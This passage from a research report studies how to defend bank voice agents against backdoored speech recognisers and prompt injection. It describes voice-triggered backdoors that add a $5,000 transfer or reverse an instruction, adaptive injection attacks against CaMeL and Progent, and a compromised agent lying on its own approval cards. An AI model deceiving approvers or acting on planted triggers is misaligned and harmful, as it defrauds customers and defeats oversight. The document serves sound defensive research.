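A company can avoid some of these problems by checking that a file is the one its publisher released. The check usually relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. The publisher can add a digital signature to confirm that the hash is genuine. If whoever first compiles a list of web recordings also records their hashes, a company can detect files that an attacker swaps in later, for example after buying an expired domain.

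The signature check has to cover everything that affects the model's output, including any learned prompt. Even then, a valid signature doesn't show that the publisher's own data was clean. If an insider plants a backdoor during fine-tuning, the publisher may sign the poisoned model. A record of who supplied each recording and who ran each training step would help more in that case, because the publisher could remove one contributor's data and retrain.

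### What a buyer can test

One useful test for a buyer with no access to the training data is to compare the model with the official release on speech that the seller is unlikely to have used. For example, Whisper-medium's errors on FLEURS nearly doubled whichever of the five voices Krčo and colleagues targeted. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B was even easier to catch on average, because it wrote the payload for 26.1% of clean FLEURS recordings, though the rate varied greatly between runs.

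A higher error rate doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Fine-tuning for one purpose often makes a model worse at others, and Krčo and colleagues compared their models with the original release, not with a copy fine-tuned in the same way on correct labels. A higher rate is still a reason for a buyer to ask questions or refuse the model.

Clean recordings can't reveal a backdoor that never activates by accident. If 1,000 of them produce no payload, the false activation rate is probably below 0.3%, but the attack success rate could still be anything. The buyer has to try likely triggers too. For a voice trigger, that means playing genuine recordings of the people an attacker might target and comparing the transcripts with those from the official model. If the backdoor works on half of a person's recordings, a test with ten independent recordings would miss it about 0.1% of the time. If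 it works on a fifth, the test would miss it about 11% of the time, so the buyer should use more recordings, preferably from several days and microphones.

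## Evidence on limiting what a voice agent may do

Repairs and detectors both miss some backdoors, but a false transcript does harm only if the agent can act on it. If a bank's phone agent can only read out balances, the words "transfer $5,000" in a transcript can't cause a transfer. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant, that let another extension forge a user's click and have the assistant read private email. The security firm that published the flaw rated its severity high by default and critical once a user had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

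Nearly all the measurements of such limits come from agents that take text, and researchers have not repeated them with sound.

### Why a false transcript passes as the user's request

Text agents usually meet hostile instructions in a web page or an email, so several defences separate the user's request from everything else the agent reads. The best known is Google DeepMind's CaMeL. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one language model turns the user's request into a plan, and a second reads untrusted material but has no access to tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call. A bank's rule might permit a payment only if the payee came from the user:

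$$\text{source}(\text{payee}) \subseteq \{\text{user}\}.$$

An account number hidden in an email fails this test, but one that a poisoned speech front end adds to the transcript passes, because the agent receives the whole transcript as the user's message.

This gap follows from assumptions that researchers state openly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's direct input as trustworthy, but warns that this can be wrong, for example if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that nobody has tampered with the model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the CaMeL design to agents that read screenshots, and fixes the plan before the agent looks at the screen. If the user dictated the task through a poisoned front end,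 that plan would already include the attacker's payment.

The design is better suited to attacks hidden in a video's soundtrack. When a user types a request to summarise the video, a model without tools could process the soundtrack, which is third-party material. A hidden instruction could still corrupt the summary, but it could not make that model send an email. The design doesn't work when an attacker talks over the user, because the request and the attack are then in the same microphone signal.

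### How these designs do against adaptive attackers

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments a task needs. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them during the task. The adaptive attack therefore described the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get that model to permit it. The researchers ran everything three times with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

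| Simulated service | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent and adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, no defence | Tasks completed under standard attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

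The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on Slack, perhaps because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to follow it. The test is therefore only weak evidence that Progent can withstand a skilled attacker. Progent also needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

*AutoDojo* tests a stronger attacker, who has another language model rewrite the hostile text over six rounds and learns only whether each version worked. On GPT-4o-mini, the rewriting raised the success rate against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, from 0% to 28.0%. Designs that restrict actions did better, with rates of 7.7% for Progent and 6.4% for DRIFT. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. CaMeL's developers had reported a smaller drop, from 84% to 77%, but they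 used a stronger model, o3.

Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests were riskier. With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user let outside material, such as a to-do list on a web page, determine the action, and 17.3% when the request specified everything. People may well speak to an agent more vaguely than they type, but nobody has measured whether this makes voice agents easier to attack.

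None of these tests altered the user's own request, so the low success rates are no evidence of protection against a poisoned front end.

### Limits on payees and amounts

*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that rules on tool calls can block some unsafe actions even after an attack has corrupted the model's plan. If a bank's agent can pay only accounts that the customer has already saved, it can't send $5,000 to a stranger, whether the request came from a backdoor or from a hidden instruction. The rule doesn't stop the agent from paying a saved account twice, or stop a backdoor from removing a "not" from an instruction about a genuine payment.

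A ceiling on each payment limits the loss, but an attacker who knows the ceiling can keep each payment below it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that also adds up a user's recent actions. By default, it asks for approval once they exceed five actions or $200 in ten minutes. Payments just within that limit could still total nearly $28,800 a day, so a bank would need a daily limit too.

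Customers may not set useful limits themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people without a software background choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action before supervising a simulated assistant. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about spending money. When the assistant later asked about actions outside the task, they approved 66.8% of those actions. A bank that leaves the rules to its customers may face many confirmation requests and have few firm limits.

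### Confirmation on a separate channel

Asking "Shall I transfer $5,000?" and waiting for a spoken yes may not protect the customer if a phone agent's speech front end is poisoned, because the answer passes through the same model as the original request. A backdoor triggered by the customer's voice can activate again on the reply, and Krčo and colleagues showed that a model can learn to reverse what a speaker said. Tapping a button in the bank's app bypasses the speech model, so it can block actions caused by either backdoors or hidden instructions, provided the customer reads the request and refuses it.

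Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and it applies to exactly the action that follows. In four of the eight agent frameworks they could check for the second condition, the action could change after the approval. European payment rules already require something similar to that condition for remote payments, where the customer's approval code has to be tied to the payee and the amount.

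Researchers compared approval cards on which the agent described its own action with cards on which separate software wrote the description from the actual tool call. When a compromised agent lied about its action, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the agent-written cards and 3% with the software-written ones. The approver in this test was a program that compared the card with the user's task. With a simulated approver who believed any explanation from the agent, the software-written cards made no difference until the researchers removed the agent's explanation from them.

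The team also used 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they relied on the agent's description and 98% when they relied on the trusted card. This result is unlikely to carry over to a poisoned front end. An automatic approver, like the second model that Xie and Wei-Kocsis added to their robot, would have only the false transcript to check, and only the customer would know what they had actually said.

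Showing the card on a second device had no measurable benefit over showing a trusted card on the agent's own machine, but none of the attacks tampered with that machine's display. The gateway added about 3.5 milliseconds to a call, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the person.

### Do people read what they approve?

The largest study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

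Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. Still, other evidence supports the results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that fatigue and lack of time affected how closely software practitioners watched their agents.

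People did better when Yan described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those outside the task. Some of these actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. Participants approved 23 of 68 requests (34%) for the two unrequested purchases, $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass. A bank payment is more like these purchases than like a shell command, but Yan's participants were spending imaginary money and reading a screen rather than talking on the phone.

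### Showing the transcript first

An agent can also display the transcript and wait before it acts. If a poisoned front end had added a payment request, the customer would see words they never said. They would be much more likely to overlook a missing "not". On many phone calls, the customer has no screen to read, and if the agent reads the transcript aloud instead, the customer's correction goes back through the suspect model.

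A correct transcript is weaker reassurance with an audio language model, because a backdoored model could transcribe the customer's words accurately and still call the payment tool with different details. Displaying the proposed payment from the tool call would expose the discrepancy, so it is more useful than displaying the transcript.

### Comparing two transcripts

A second speech model can check the first without involving the customer. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed running several recognisers on the same recording and raising an alarm when their transcripts differ greatly. The method was more than 98% accurate with one extra recogniser and 99.88% accurate with several. The tests used recordings altered to fool the recognisers of the time, not backdoors.

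The comparison should work well against the backdoor in the bank experiment, because a clean model would not write the extra request for $5,000, but Krčo and colleagues didn't test it. It should also catch noise designed for one model. It would miss a foreign-language command that both models understand, and could miss a backdoor if both models were built on the same poisoned encoder or trained on the same poisoned data.

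The main drawback of requiring two transcripts to match is that they can also differ on ordinary speech. On clean celebrity interviews, Krčo and colleagues found a word error rate of about 11% when they scored one Whisper model's transcripts against another's. If each word had an independent 11% chance of differing, the two transcripts of a five-word command would differ 44% of the time ($1 - 0.89^5$). A bank would do better to compare the payments that the two transcripts lead to. "Pay the plumber Friday" and "Pay the plumber on Friday" should produce the same payment, while an added transfer or a reversed instruction would produce a different result.

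The same method could check an audio language model's tool call against one from a separate cascade. It would raise false alarms in cases like those Mangla tested, where a tone of voice or a background sound changes which action is correct.

### Verifying the speaker

Speaker verification can stop a stranger who calls the bank or gives a command to someone else's device. It can't stop a backdoor triggered by the rightful user's own voice, because that voice matches. A cloned voice may also pass, and the verification model could have a backdoor too.

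*Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (2026) suggests replacing explicit security checks with a voice check that runs in the background of a call. That would save time, but a matching voice is only evidence of who is speaking and doesn't confirm what they asked for.

Current agents also handle identity poorly. According to *μ-Bench*, tool frameworks accept the agent's own statement of who made a request, without checking the speaker. A rule that only a parent may spend money therefore fails if the agent mistakes a child for the parent. *VAmoS Bench* tested eleven voice agents on simulated spoken phone calls. The agents passed 32 of 33 calls with a spoken prompt injection, but only 11 of 33 in which the caller repeatedly failed the identity check and 13 of 33 in which the caller tried to find out which detail was wrong. An agent that refuses a payment can still reveal information that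 helps the caller pass the check next time.

### What makers document

In published accounts, makers of voice agents describe their safeguards more often than they report measurements of them. Xu and colleagues give the example of Yuma, whose agent identifies the caller, looks up the order and gets spoken confirmation before it changes an address or issues a refund. They note that this is the vendor's own description, not an independent test of whether the agent authorises the right people or can reverse a mistake. A poisoned front end can also corrupt spoken confirmation.

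### A bank transfer under two limits

Suppose a customer says "Pay the plumber on Friday" and a poisoned front end adds a request to transfer $5,000 to a new account. In the experiment by Krčo and colleagues, the most compliant agent given Whisper's transcripts made such a transfer after about 77% of the target's recordings.

The bank's first option is to show every payment in its app and wait for the customer to tap to approve it. If customers approved the transfer as often as Yan's participants approved unrequested purchases, it would go through after about 26% of recordings ($0.77 \times 0.34$). If they were as careless as Anthropic's testers, the figure would be about 67%. Even 26% may be too high, because a $5,000 payment to a stranger should attract more attention than a lounge pass. Nobody has tested this with bank customers.

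Yan's participants took about 8 seconds per decision, so a customer who makes 20 payments a month would spend about 160 seconds confirming them, plus the time to unlock the phone and open the app. Somebody who is driving, or who called because they can't use the app, might not be able to pay at all.

The second option is to allow payments of up to $200 to saved payees, within a daily limit, and ask the customer to approve the rest. If 18 of the 20 payments qualify, the customer spends about 16 seconds a month answering two requests. The fraudulent transfer still needs a tap, because it is large and the payee is new. The customer may also read the request more carefully, since Anthropic's testers missed more as the number of prompts grew. The drawback is that the bank loses this chance to catch small frauds. If the payload were "and also pay the second invoice", and the plumber's second invoice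 were for $150, the payment would go through without the customer's approval.
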